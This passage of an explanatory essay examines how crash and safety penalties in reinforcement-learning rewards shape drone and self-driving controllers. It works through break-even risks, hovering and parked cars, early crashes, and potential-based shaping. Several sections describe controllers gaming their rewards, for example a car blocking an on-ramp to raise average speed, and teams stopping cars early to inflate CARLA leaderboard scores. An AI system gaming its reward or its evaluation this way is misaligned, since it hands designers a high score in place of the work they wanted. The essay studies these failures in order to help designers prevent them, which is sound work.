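| 2.5 m away | 0.95 m | 0.8% | 8.42 s |
| 5 m away | 0.94 m | 0.6% | 8.48 s |

The graded penalty increased the margin by about 40% and cut crashes by more than two-thirds, while laps became 1–2% slower. Starting the penalty farther away did not widen the margin further, presumably because a drone at the centre of a gate can't get any farther from the frame. The rewards for later racing drones include similar terms. *MonoRace* (2026) penalises off-centre crossings, and *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate bonus that falls from 30 points at the centre to zero at the edge.

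*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) found a similar effect in simulated ground robots that had to reach goals without entering hazards. The training method was supposed to keep the total penalty at zero, but the robots still entered hazards when the penalty began only at a violation. When the penalty began farther from the hazards, violations stopped, but the robots earned less reward.

They also used an evolutionary search to design the cost. It began with 50 random cost functions, kept the 10% that led to the fewest violations, and altered those to make the next generation. The function they chose in the end also penalized robots for being next to a hazard. This is fairly strong evidence for starting the penalty early, because the search was not set up to add a margin. Robots trained with this function also earned much more reward than those trained with the hand-made margin.

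One of the hand-written penalties that He and colleagues tried lowered a robot's score when it moved towards the nearest hazard and raised the score when it moved away, but violations continued. Like the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, these changes largely cancel out over a round trip, so a robot could pass through a hazard and regain the lost points on the way out.

Starting the penalty before the drone reaches a forbidden zone doesn't guarantee safe behavior. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Crazyflie drone had to reach hover targets in an arena with moving obstacles. It was penalized when it entered a safety margin around an obstacle or the arena boundary, or was predicted to enter one within half a second. In simulation, the controller trained with these penalties still gave up safety for a higher return. One possible explanation,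 based on the drone calculation, is that the penalties were too small relative to the task's reward, but the study does not report how close the drone came to the boundary.

### When the edge is the right place

Staying at the edge is correct behaviour if the boundary already includes the margin the designers want. Racing is the clearest case. The off-course penalty in the 2024 Gran Turismo study applies only when at least three tyres are outside the track limits, so a car can put two tyres over the line without losing points. The car is meant to use that space because the aim is the fastest lap the rules allow.

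Some researchers deliberately train controllers to move to the edge. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks with a limit on total cost. If the limit rules out the solution that would otherwise be best, the best permitted controller uses the whole allowance. Standard training methods often settle short of the limit, so a real controller may keep more distance than the drone calculation predicts. The paper proposes a method that steers towards the limit, which is sensible if the designers really accept that much cost.

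Designers can build in a safety margin by triggering the penalty or cutoff before the vehicle reaches the actual hazard. Verraest and colleagues placed invisible gates before and after each real one to allow for the thickness of the gate and the size of the drone. They also ended a training run if the drone was less than half a metre above the ground while descending fast or tilting steeply. With that rule, the drone learned to climb before it accelerated forward.

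The trigger's position also depends on which part of the vehicle the code checks. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) measures clearance from the drone's centre of mass. Under such a rule, a drone at zero clearance has half its body past the obstacle's edge, unless the designers have enlarged the obstacles to allow for the drone's size.

The camera drone's designers could start the flat penalty 30 m outside the real boundary. At C = 100, the drone would then hover 36.5 m from the zone. If the wind were twice as strong as in training, the drone would come closer than 30 m about 5% of the time but would almost never enter the zone. Where the designers draw this line would matter just as much if they limited the drone's time inside it or added a shield to turn the drone back.

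A fixed line is harder to choose when the right distance keeps changing. A car passing a parked van at walking pace needs less room than one passing at 50 km/h, and a line far enough from the van for the faster car could stop the slower one from getting down a narrow street.

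## Why do some controllers stop short of the goal, and others crash early?

The camera drone could earn points from anywhere near the building, but most vehicles have to reach a destination and risk crashing on the way. If the crash penalty is large compared with the reward for arriving, a controller can score better by staying where it is. If it loses points for every moment of driving, it can score better by crashing, because a crash ends the run and stops the deductions.

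### The break-even risk

Suppose a drone has to fly through a narrow gap to reach its goal. It earns R points for arriving and loses C points for crashing, and either event ends the run. If it hovers in front of the gap until the time runs out, it scores 0. When an attempt ends in a crash with probability p, the attempt is worth

(1 − p) × R − p × C

points on average. This is more than 0 only if

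p < R / (R + C).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. At a higher crash probability, the drone scores better by hovering.

| Reward for arriving | Penalty for crashing | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

Discounting usually lowers the break-even risk, because a crash on the way comes sooner than an arrival and so is discounted less. If the goal is 100 steps away and crashes happen around step 50, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the 100-point reward to 37 points and the 1,000-point penalty to 605. The break-even risk falls from 9.1% to 5.7%.

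A drone should wait when wind makes the gap temporarily too dangerous. Never going is a fault, but whether it counts as gaming the penalty depends on how safely a skilled controller could make the trip. Suppose a skilled controller would crash in 2% of its attempts. With a penalty of 1,000, each attempt is worth 98 − 20 = 78 points on average, so a drone that hovers is missing out on points, which is a learning failure. With a penalty of 10,000, each attempt is worth 98 − 200 = −102 points on average, so hovering scores higher. If the designers wanted the drone to fly at a 2% risk, the hovering drone is gaming the penalty.

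The designers might also have intended the penalty to be this large. A penalty of 10,000 against a reward of 100 makes one crash as bad as a hundred lost deliveries, which may be right for a drone above a crowd. If so, the drone should stay where it is until someone builds a safer one.

### Why a beginner learns to wait

Controllers often crash early in training. One that crashes in half its attempts averages −450 points per attempt with a crash penalty of 1,000, and −4,950 with a penalty of 10,000. Hovering scores 0, so training shifts the controller towards it.

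To make flying worthwhile, the controller would have to cut its crash rate from 50% to below 9.1%. That takes practice, and the more it hovers, the less practice it gets. If it needs 2,000 attempts to become good enough but, after some early crashes, sets off in only one run out of every thousand, it would need two million runs. Most of its attempts will also end in a crash, which pushes it further towards hovering. Training algorithms keep some randomness in a controller's actions to counter this, but small random movements around a hover seldom add up to a flight of several metres through a gap.

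A larger penalty makes this worse because the controller has to reach a lower crash rate and each failed attempt lowers its reward more. A fixed penalty for touching a wall made the racing-game cars of 2020 brake and stand still, possibly because of this problem. They could have earned far more reward by driving, so it was probably a learning failure.

### Cars that hardly move

If the reward consists only of a collision penalty, R is zero and so is the break-even risk. Any chance of a crash then makes driving score worse than staying parked.

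Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, included two such rewards among the fourteen that they compared with their own. They trained the controllers in one of CARLA's simulated towns, with the same network design and a million steps of practice for each reward. A run ended if the car hit something, strayed more than 3 metres from its lane or spent 90 seconds below 1 km/h. These are some of the results, averaged over three training runs:

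| Reward | Average speed | Runs that reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only, trained with SAC | 0.37 km/h | 0% |
| Collision penalty only, trained with PPO | 0.43 km/h | 0% |
| LORD | 0.17 km/h | 0% |
| LORD-Speed | 18.9 km/h | 67% |
| DriveMind | 19.4 km/h | 97% |

The two cars with only a collision penalty covered about 5 and 15 metres per run. The 90-second rule gave them no incentive to drive farther, because they could not earn points by continuing and lost none when the rule ended a run.

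This is a simple form of gaming under the two-part test, because a parked car and a perfect driver both score 0. The controllers may never have learned to drive, since the reward didn't favor driving over staying parked, but longer training wouldn't have fixed that.

LORD gives a similar result by a different method. It uses a model trained on images and text to penalise scenes that resemble an undesired state, and it doesn't reward good ones. LORD-Speed, which judging by its name adds a term for speed, brought the car up to normal town speeds, but its average impact speed in collisions also rose, from 0.02 to 2.8 km/h. Wasif and colleagues saw their car's average speed fall from 19.4 to 0.58 km/h when they removed the reward term that scores speed, lane position, heading and stability together.

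A car can also crawl when its reward does include progress. A baseline called ASAP-RL, which rewards progress and overtaking, averaged 1.25 km/h in the same comparison and never reached the goal safely. The text of *DriveMind* describes it as driving aggressively, which seems inconsistent with that speed. This car could have earned points by driving on, so its slowness looks like a learning failure. It may also mean that settings chosen for one reward don't suit another. A low average speed alone therefore doesn't show that the collision penalty caused the crawling.

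A car rewarded for moving may still learn to drive too slowly. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained a car on a simulated four-lane highway, at first rewarding it for every second its speed was above zero. The car learned to avoid collisions but became, in their view, too conservative. A slow car earned as much per second as a fast one and was less likely to crash, so driving slowly scored at least as well as the faster driving they wanted. They switched to a reward for accelerating or holding a high speed, and report that this removed the problem.

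### The car that blocked the on-ramp

A controller can also stop because stopping helps the other traffic. The best-known case comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the study of nine deliberately imperfect rewards. In one of its simulations, cars merge from an on-ramp onto a highway. Most follow the car-following rule IDM, and a trained controller sets the acceleration of the rest. The designers wanted short commutes and smooth driving. In one version, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time in the written reward with the average speed of all the cars.

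The two measures were nearly interchangeable for small neural networks, whose controlled car merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly. But larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

A made-up example shows why staying on the ramp scores well. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway at 30 m/s and one is on the ramp. If it merges and everyone slows to 28 m/s, the average speed is 28 m/s. If it stops on the ramp, the average is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21, or 28.6 m/s, because one zero barely lowers the average of so many cars. An average of commute times would have reflected that the stopped car never arrives. Stopping scores better only if the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp. With two cars waiting, the average drops to 27.3 m/s and merging scores better.

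This is clearly gaming, because Pan and colleagues measured both rewards and found that the larger networks scored higher on the written one and lower on the true one. The true reward dropped sharply beyond a certain network size. They found similar sudden changes for two of the three other imperfect rewards in their traffic simulations.

The case of the car on the ramp involved no safety penalty, so it belongs here only as an example of a vehicle that earns points by not arriving. The drone that learns to hover because it crashes too often will stop hovering and fly once it has more skill, whereas the car blocked traffic only when its controller was skilled enough to discover that blocking earned points.

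### A benchmark that rewarded stopping

For a time, the CARLA Leaderboard, one of the main tests of driving software, also gave better scores to cars that stopped early. It multiplies the percentage of a route that a car completes by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each violation. Under the formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every violation multiplied the infraction score by a further factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

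Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this does on long routes. Let I be the factor by which violations shrink a car's score over an average kilometre, and L the length of the route in kilometres. A car that stops after a fraction x of the route can expect a score of about

100 × x × I^(xL).

The completed share of the route grows steadily with distance, while the infraction score shrinks exponentially, so beyond some point each extra kilometre lowers the overall score. Setting the derivative to zero puts that point at −1/ln(I) kilometres for any route length, where I is the fraction of the infraction score that remains after each kilometre. The team's car had an estimated I of 0.43, so its best stopping distance was 1.18 km on routes of about 10.3 km. On such routes, only a car with an I above 0.907 would score best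 by driving to the end.

The team then exploited the flaw by programming the car to set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km. On CARLA's official validation routes, the average share of the route completed fell from 69% to 11%, but the score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, even though the car drove no better than before.

*CarLLaVA* (2024) also programs its car to stop after a set distance, but only once the steering is nearly straight, so that it doesn't halt in the middle of a junction and get hit. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the highest score under version 2.0 is only 6.8 out of 100, so gaining a few points by stopping could decide the ranking.

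It is less certain how widespread the practice was. Zimmerlin and colleagues argue that every good entry must have stopped early, on purpose or in effect, because none completed more than about 18% of the distance. But a car can also cover little distance because it gets stuck or leaves its route. UniAD, which they tested without a programmed stop, completed 1.4% of the validation routes.

In these cases the developers, rather than their controllers, gamed the benchmark. The team's car had learned by copying a rule-based expert driver, so it had no explicit reward to game, and its designers added the stop by hand afterwards. A controller trained by trial and error on the same formula would have been rewarded for the trick and could have found it by itself.

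CARLA acknowledged the problem and announced a new version, 2.1, from March 2025. Entrants, it wrote, were now looking for "the best possible moment to stop" instead of improving their software. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed scoring cars on violations per kilometre. The organisers chose a different repair, and the infraction score in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* is

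1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all violations),

with a coefficient of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle and 0.4 for a red light. For a first violation, little has changed. Hitting one pedestrian still halves the score. The difference appears when violations pile up. After nine pedestrian collisions, a tenth would have halved the score again under the old formula, but under the new one it lowers the score by only 9%.

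The effect on early stopping is easy to see for a car that hits one other vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route:

| The car stops after | Score under version 2.0 | Score under version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

If violations occur at a constant rate, the new score always rises with distance. Stopping early can still score higher in some cases, because danger is rarely spread evenly. For example, a car that has driven 60% of a route without a fault and has a difficult pedestrian crossing ahead scores 60 if it stops, 100 if it finishes cleanly, and 50 if it finishes after hitting one pedestrian. Driving on gives a higher expected score unless the chance of hitting the pedestrian is above 80%. Few cars are that likely to hit someone, and developers can't plan a stop around a particular crossing because the test routes are secret.

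### When waiting costs points too

The usual remedy for a vehicle that won't move is to charge it for the time it takes. If waiting until the end of the run costs W points in total, an attempt only has to beat −W, and the break-even risk becomes

(R + W) / (R + C).

With a reward of 100 and a crash penalty of 1,000, the break-even crash risk was 9.1% when waiting had no penalty. A waiting penalty of 500 raises it to 55%, so the drone now flies at the gap, even when it's slightly more likely to crash than not. If the waiting penalty is more than 1,000, the break-even risk is above 100%, so even a certain crash scores better than waiting.

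A hobby project shows how hard it can be to predict whether a controller will stop short of the goal or crash early. V. Jumle, writing for Towards Data Science in 2025, described training a simulated drone to land on a platform. Under the first version of the reward, the drone hovered, which could earn it up to 25 points a step. At 25 points a step, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 300 steps, hovering would be worth almost 2,400 points at the start of a run. The drone was gaming the reward unless landing was worth more than that.

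After Jumle redesigned the reward so that hovering lost points, the drone hovered below the platform. Without discounting, hovering for a full run of 300 steps lost about 950 points, made up of roughly 1.5 for each step and another 500 for still being in the air at the end. A crash lost only 200 points, so the hovering seems puzzling at first.

Training counts later points for less, though, and the discount factor in Jumle's code was 0.99. Seen from the start of the run, the costs of hovering are

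1.5 × (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 143 points for the 300 steps, and

500 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 25 points for running out of time.

The total is about 167 points, less than the 200 for crashing immediately. The 500-point penalty was meant to force the drone to land, but because it was 300 steps away, it counted for only 5% of its full value.

This comes from arithmetic on the code, not from the project's measurements, and it explains only part of the behaviour. As the time limit approaches, its penalty counts for more again. From about step 107, crashing at once would incur a smaller penalty than hovering to the end. Among the ways of not landing, hovering for a while and then crashing would score best, but a drone could make that switch only if its inputs included the elapsed time.

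Landing would have been better than hovering or crashing. Even with no bonus, a drone that landed after 100 steps at the same 1.5 points a step would have lost only about 95 points after discounting. Hovering below the platform was therefore a learning failure. Discounting encouraged it by keeping the total penalty for hovering below that of the crashes an unskilled drone could expect while trying to land.

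### Crashing to end the run

Jumle's drone would have lost 200 points by crashing. In other set-ups, a controller loses almost nothing by crashing and loses more if it keeps driving.

*Reward Redesign*, an undated project page, describes a controller for one car among several others on a ring road in the traffic simulator SUMO. The reward deducted points for vehicles not driving at the target speed of 15 m/s, for a wrong gap to the car ahead, and for hard acceleration or braking. It had no positive terms, so even perfect driving could score no more than 0. A collision deducted 1 point and ended the run.

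SUMO normally prevents a car from driving into the one in front. With that protection switched off, the controller lost about 0.5 points a step, or about 2,500 points over a full run of 5,000 steps. A car that crashed at step 100 lost only about 51 points, 50 for driving and 1 for the crash. According to the project page, this is why the controller learned to collide early.

Discounting doesn't remove the incentive to crash early. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving to the end loses 50 points and crashing at step 100 loses 32. Without discounting, the collision penalty would have to rise from 1 point to about 2,450 to deter the crash, though a run a tenth as long would need only about a tenth of that. According to the page, no fixed collision penalty can solve the problem reliably.

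Whether crashing early counts as gaming depends on how well a skilled controller could score by driving on. Losing 0.5 points a step is the result of driving badly. With four vehicles on the road, it corresponds to three of them being about 4 m/s off the target speed. A car that crashes at step 100 loses 51 points in total, so a driver that lasts 5,000 steps does better if it loses less than 0.01 points a step. To do that, it would have to keep the three vehicles within about 0.6 m/s of the target on average, with the other two terms close to zero. If a skilled controller can do this, crashing is a learning failure, much like that of the beginner that learned to hover. If traffic on the ring can't be kept that steady, crashing is the best available choice under the written reward, which makes it gaming.

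The evidence for the explanation is also limited. The page gives no crash count or score comparison. It first attributes the collisions to an emergency brake that checked only a tenth of a second ahead, too short to catch a car closing in fast. It later reports that a similar safety check worked once the reward had changed, which favours the reward-based explanation. But the newer version also sets a maximum gap to the car ahead, so the reward change may not fully account for the improvement.

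To address this, the project shifted the reward so that every step scores between 0 and 1 and a collision scores 0. A car that crashes then loses all the reward it could still have earned. The Tartu cars with high collision weights faced a similar loss without this shift, because crashing made them miss the remaining waypoints.

A car can also crash early for the opposite reason, because its reward for speed is so large. Srinivasan and colleagues initially gave their highway car a large reward for speed. It learned to accelerate all the time and soon hit something, so they had to lower the reward. Even in their final version, a collision lost the car 1 point and each step spent accelerating or driving at top speed earned 0.5, so two fast steps made up for a crash. The main deterrent was that a crash ended the run, which could otherwise last about 40 seconds, and the car lost any rewards it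 could still have earned. A larger speed reward increases that loss, because a car that overtook safely at full speed would collect the reward for the whole run. The early crashes were therefore probably a learning failure, in which the controller learned that speed earns points before it learned to change lanes.

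## Can the penalty itself be repaired?

Designers can fix many of these faults by rewriting the reward, and they can find some of them with simple arithmetic before training begins. Increasing the penalty alone seldom helps. The camera drone's margin barely grew with its penalty, and the Tartu cars hit the road border just as often once the collision weight passed 0.25. Designers usually get better results by changing which behaviour earns points, where the penalty starts or what happens after a crash. But even a well-designed reward covers only the events its designers thought to list.

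### Eight checks on a written reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving controllers. They studied ten of them closely, writing to the researchers for details that the papers left out, and could calculate scores for nine. (In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.) From this work they drew up eight checks:

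| Fault to look for | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that it is harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly reward ways of driving, and 2 more arguably do |
| A higher score for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance for risk | None of 9 demands safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
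| A loophole that training can find | One clear case, in a racing game |
| A missing outcome, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| The same outcome counted twice | No count |
| Weights tuned by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| An incomplete description of the training task | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four means that the reward itself has a problem. The other four are warnings.

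"Shaping" is extra reward for driving in a way that looks promising. It gives an untrained controller something to learn from before its first successful trip. Some of the 13 papers used rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or overtaking, and others used penalties for changing lanes. The behaviour they encourage usually accompanies good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the reward favoured the middle of the track, and the team that built it acknowledged that its cars stayed there instead of taking the best line. Knox and colleagues advise designers to measure outcomes and let the controller work out how to achieve them.

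The review found few blatant loopholes, and Knox and colleagues suspect trial and error is the reason. A designer who sees a car driving in circles changes the reward weights until the circling stops. But this tuning fits the reward to one training algorithm and one length of training, and teams often train for longer once they have settled on a reward. The cars that blocked the on-ramp show the danger, because small networks trained on the same reward had merged normally.

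### How much crash risk a reward accepts

To test a reward's risk tolerance, Knox and colleagues compare a car that reaches its destination, one that drives well until it crashes halfway, and one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, yet seven of the nine rewards give the crash more points. One of the seven, published with the CARLA simulator, gives 1 point per metre, so on a 1 km route the car that crashes halfway scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0. The reviewers read the formula as subtracting at most 0.00002 points for collision damage.

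The other two rewards have the order right, so the next step is to find the success rate p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

score for parking = p × score for arriving + (1 − p) × score for crashing

The remainder, 1 − p, is the break-even risk from the previous section. One of the two rewards comes from LeTS-Drive, which trained a car to drive through crowds, and the other from a study of crossing intersections.

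| | LeTS-Drive | Intersection study |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | −31.4 | 0.8 |
| Staying parked until time runs out | −120 | −1 |
| Crashing halfway | −2,342 | −10.1 |
| Break-even risk | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Distance per collision at that risk | 1.02 km | 0.11 km |

(The review's appendix prints a different crash score for LeTS-Drive, but the one here follows from the reward formula and fits the published break-even point.)

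The distances are short because the trips are short, with a LeTS-Drive route covering about 40 metres. A 3.8% risk allows about 25 successful trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, who drive about 2,000 times as far per collision. Setting even that standard would require raising the intersection study's collision penalty from 10 points to about 180,000.

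The comparison is harsh in one respect, because it sets every simulated collision at a junction or in a crowd against police-reported crashes on all kinds of road, and a kilometre of junctions is more dangerous than an average kilometre. This might explain part of the 2,000-fold gap, but a large gap would remain.

The calculation also reveals side effects that are hard to see in the formula. For example, a longer time limit can double the acceptable risk of a crash without any change to the collision penalty. The intersection study deducts 0.01 points per step, and the figures above assume a 20-second limit, but the study allowed 60 seconds at junctions with a blocked view. There, a car that stays parked loses 3 points instead of 1, and if crossing still takes four seconds, the break-even risk rises from 16.5% to 35%.

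One objection to strict penalties is that an untrained controller would learn to stay parked, like the drone that hovers in front of the gap. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a controller that can already drive, or starting with a collision weight small enough for an untrained one to learn from and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They did not test either idea.

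### Has practice changed?

Later reviews suggest that little has changed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that driving rewards are often poorly formulated, lack standardisation and ignore the driving context. It calls for a framework to validate them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats the advice to measure outcomes, but still considers shaping effective and reward design an open problem. It also warns that combining a bonus for staying near the lane centre with safety penalties can leave a car stuck behind slower traffic.

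*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, also lists shaping terms, including penalties for jerky steering, terms for keeping a safe distance and a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car would also receive this bonus. Someone would need to repeat the nine calculations on newer rewards to find out whether the share of faulty ones has fallen.

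### A reward that fails the check, and cars that mostly don't crash

The same calculation can be done for one recent reward. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated cars on traffic scenes Waymo had recorded on real roads. Each car had about nine seconds to reach a goal. It earned 1 point for arriving and lost 0.75 points for each collision and each time it left the road. It could keep driving after a collision.

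A car that hits another vehicle and then reaches its goal scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points, more than the 0 it would score by standing still. The reward therefore fails the parked-car check. A second collision would lower the score to −0.5.

Discounting reduces the fault but doesn't remove it. The discount factor in training was 0.99, so at the moment of a collision, a goal n steps away is worth 0.99ⁿ points. That exceeds the 0.75 points lost in the collision only if the car reaches the goal within 28 steps, or 2.8 seconds. If the car collides earlier than that, it ends up worse off than if it had never moved.

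The trained cars seldom collided. In 10,000 scenes that the team had kept out of training, an average of 0.44% of the vehicles in a scene hit something, 0.31% left the road and 99.81% reached their goals. Without the vehicles that started right beside their goals, the figures were 0.5% for collisions, 0.6% for leaving the road and 99.4% for reaching the goal.

The reward tolerates collisions but didn't produce reckless cars, because a skilled car has a better option than crashing or staying parked. A clean drive scores 1 point, four times as much as a drive with one collision, so training favours the clean drive wherever the controller can find one. The parked-car check only compares a crash with doing nothing, so it measures how much risk the reward allows a bad driver to take but can't predict how well the controller will learn to drive.

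The fault could still matter when a car has no safe way to reach its goal within nine seconds. If it can get there only by scraping past another vehicle near the end, it scores more by doing so than by waiting. Cornelisse and colleagues saw more collisions and off-road driving among cars with distant goals, which tried to squeeze through narrow spaces before time ran out. They don't say how many of those cars reached their goals, so it is unclear whether the cars that collided were gaming the penalty or making mistakes.

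These rates are low for simulated cars but far higher than the rate for human drivers. A collision in 0.5% of nine-second drives is about one every 30 minutes, which would be one every 18 km at an average speed of 36 km/h. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one every 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco. The simulated scenes also left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

### Shaping that cancels out

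Designers who want to guide a beginner without changing what the reward favours can use the method of Ng, Harada and Russell. They choose a potential Φ, a number for every state that is higher where the vehicle is closer to success. For each step from a state s to the next state s′, the controller receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor.

Over a run, these extras cancel. The potential of each state enters the sum once with a plus sign, when the vehicle arrives there, and once with a minus sign, when it takes the next step. The factor γ makes the two equal in size after discounting. Over a run of T steps, only the two ends remain:

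total extra = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the total is −Φ(first state). The controller can't affect its starting point, so every way of flying or driving from there gets the same total, and the ranking of controllers doesn't change.

Suppose a drone earns 100 points for landing on a pad, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. To guide it there, the designers add 2 points for every step it spends within a metre of the pad. The drone then hovers near the pad indefinitely, because that is worth 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200 points, twice as much as landing.

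Now replace the bonus with a potential of 20 within a metre of the pad and 0 everywhere else, including on the pad after landing:

| What the drone does | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Comes within a metre | 0.99 × 20 − 0 = +19.8 |
| Hovers there for one step | 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2 |
| Lands, or flies away again | 0 − 20 = −20 |

The drone still gets an early signal that it is making progress. But after discounting, the extra points add up to zero whether it lands at once, hovers for 100 steps first or never lands. Hovering near the goal no longer raises its total score, so the 100 points for landing determine which behavior scores best.

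The cancellation depends on how the run ends. If the simulator stops the drone after 50 steps of hovering and the code doesn't reset the potential to zero, the drone keeps about 12 of the 19.8 points. The same happens if it crashes beside the pad and the code resets the potential only for a landing. Designers have to reset the potential at every kind of ending that belongs to the task. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight shaped rewards, and found no paper that separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the ranking intact.

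Potential-based shaping can't repair a wrong reward, because it doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. If the crash penalty is too small, shaping won't correct it. Shaping also can't keep a vehicle away from a hazard, because the vehicle regains the points it lost on approach when it leaves, as the ground robots in *AutoCost* did. A penalty meant to create a margin around a hazard has to be a lasting loss, so it belongs in the true reward.

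### Paying only for progress

*CaRL* takes the opposite approach and removes the shaping. Its reward for each step is

(percentage of the route completed in that step) × (penalty factors) − (final penalty).

The penalty factors apply to minor infractions such as speeding. Each is 1 while the car obeys the rule and lower while it doesn't. The whole route is worth 100 points, so with a factor of 0.5, a car that covers 1% of the route while speeding earns half a point instead of one. It can't earn the other half later, because it has already passed that stretch. Major infractions, such as a collision, end the run, so the car loses whatever it could have earned on the rest of the route. A collision or a red-light violation also subtracts 1 point.

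A waiting car earns nothing, which removes the incentive that the older Roach reward gave cars to slow down at green lights.

The simpler reward gives a beginner less guidance, and at first it led to worse driving. The result depended on the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps that the training program averages over each time it adjusts the controller:

| Reward | CARLA driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
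|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| *CaRL* | 21 | 38 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. With the larger mini-batch, controllers trained on the Roach reward stood still on many routes, where they kept earning points for position and heading. *CaRL* hypothesizes that this happens because averaging over more steps removes some of the randomness that would otherwise push a controller out of a poor habit. Whatever the cause, the Roach reward made it harder to use larger mini-batches, which let developers spread training over many simulators at once.

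A controller trained with the new reward for 300 million steps, with a mini-batch of 16,384, reached a driving score of 64. Roach, with its original settings, scored 22. Some of that gain came from 30 times as much training, so the table is a fairer test of the reward. A planner with hand-written rules scored 73. All these results come from simulation.

The reward in *CaRL* also fails the parked-car check. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 points and loses 1, which leaves 49, while a parked car has 0. Losing the chance to earn the other 50 points deters the crash, but this deterrent shrinks as the car gets closer to its destination. With a tenth of the route left, a crash loses the car only 11 points. A designer could raise the final penalty, but *CaRL* keeps it small so that a controller early in training isn't punished for setting off.

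Rewarding a controller in proportion to distance raises another difficulty, which Knox and colleagues illustrate with two taxi services. One always drops its passengers off halfway. The other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50 points per trip, but most passengers would prefer the second.

The developers also had to adjust the design when they moved it to nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded traffic. Every nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that had already finished would have had little reward left to lose. They therefore added a small bonus for every moment without a major infraction. A reward that works in one simulator can have a gap in another where runs end differently.

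### A parked car that isn't there

Another way to repair a penalty is to replace a trigger whose threshold is hard to set. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained a simulated car to obey requests such as "drive faster" or "stop". Their first reward function penalised the car if it failed to brake within a set distance of a red light or an occupied pedestrian crossing. The car stopped too early when this distance was long, but when it was shorter, the car escaped the penalty altogether and learned to break the rules.

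They replaced the fixed distance with an imaginary vehicle of zero length. Whenever a light turns yellow or red, or a pedestrian appears at the crossing, the simulator places this vehicle at the stop line. The car then treats the line like the back of a queue, and the part of the reward that already governs following other vehicles takes over. That part includes a penalty based on the time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit the vehicle ahead at its current speed. Below two seconds, the penalty is

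2 × ln(time to collision / 2).

It starts at zero, reaches −1.4 points at one second and −2.8 at half a second, and keeps growing as the car gets closer.

The two-second rule also adjusts the distance to the speed. The penalty starts 20 metres before the line at 10 m/s and 10 metres before it at 5 m/s. A fixed distance can't be right for both speeds. Setting the distance by speed could also help with the parked van in the narrow street.

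The car had no collisions in 25 test runs, in either the fast or the comfortable driving style. Braoui and colleagues don't give figures comparing the two stopping rules, so the evidence that the imaginary vehicle works better is their account of what happened during development. Their car also controlled only its speed. A car that could steer might drive round the imaginary vehicle, as the Tartu cars drove round the red line, unless the simulator blocked the full width of the road.

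The new reward may also have a loophole. It gives 2 points for stopping correctly at a red light. In the comfortable style, driving at the speed limit on an empty road earns at most 1.5 points per step. If the code gives the 2 points at every step of the wait, a car earns more at a red light than on the open road, so it has an incentive to arrive when the light is red. The reward subtracts 10 points for stopping without a reason but nothing for driving slowly. Nothing in the published results suggests that the car learned to do this, although the incentive resembles the one that *CaRL* gives as the reason cars were slow at green lights.

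### What should happen after a collision?

Designers also have to decide what the simulator does with a car that has just crashed. There are four common rules, and the choice can matter as much as the size of the penalty. Here is how they compare for a car that earns 1 point for arriving and, where there is a penalty, loses 0.75 for a collision, without discounting:

| After a collision | Score for a drive with one collision | Crash risk at which driving scores no better than standing still |
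|---|---|---|
| The run ends, with a penalty | −0.75 | 57% |
| The car has to stay where it is, with a penalty | −0.75 | 57% |
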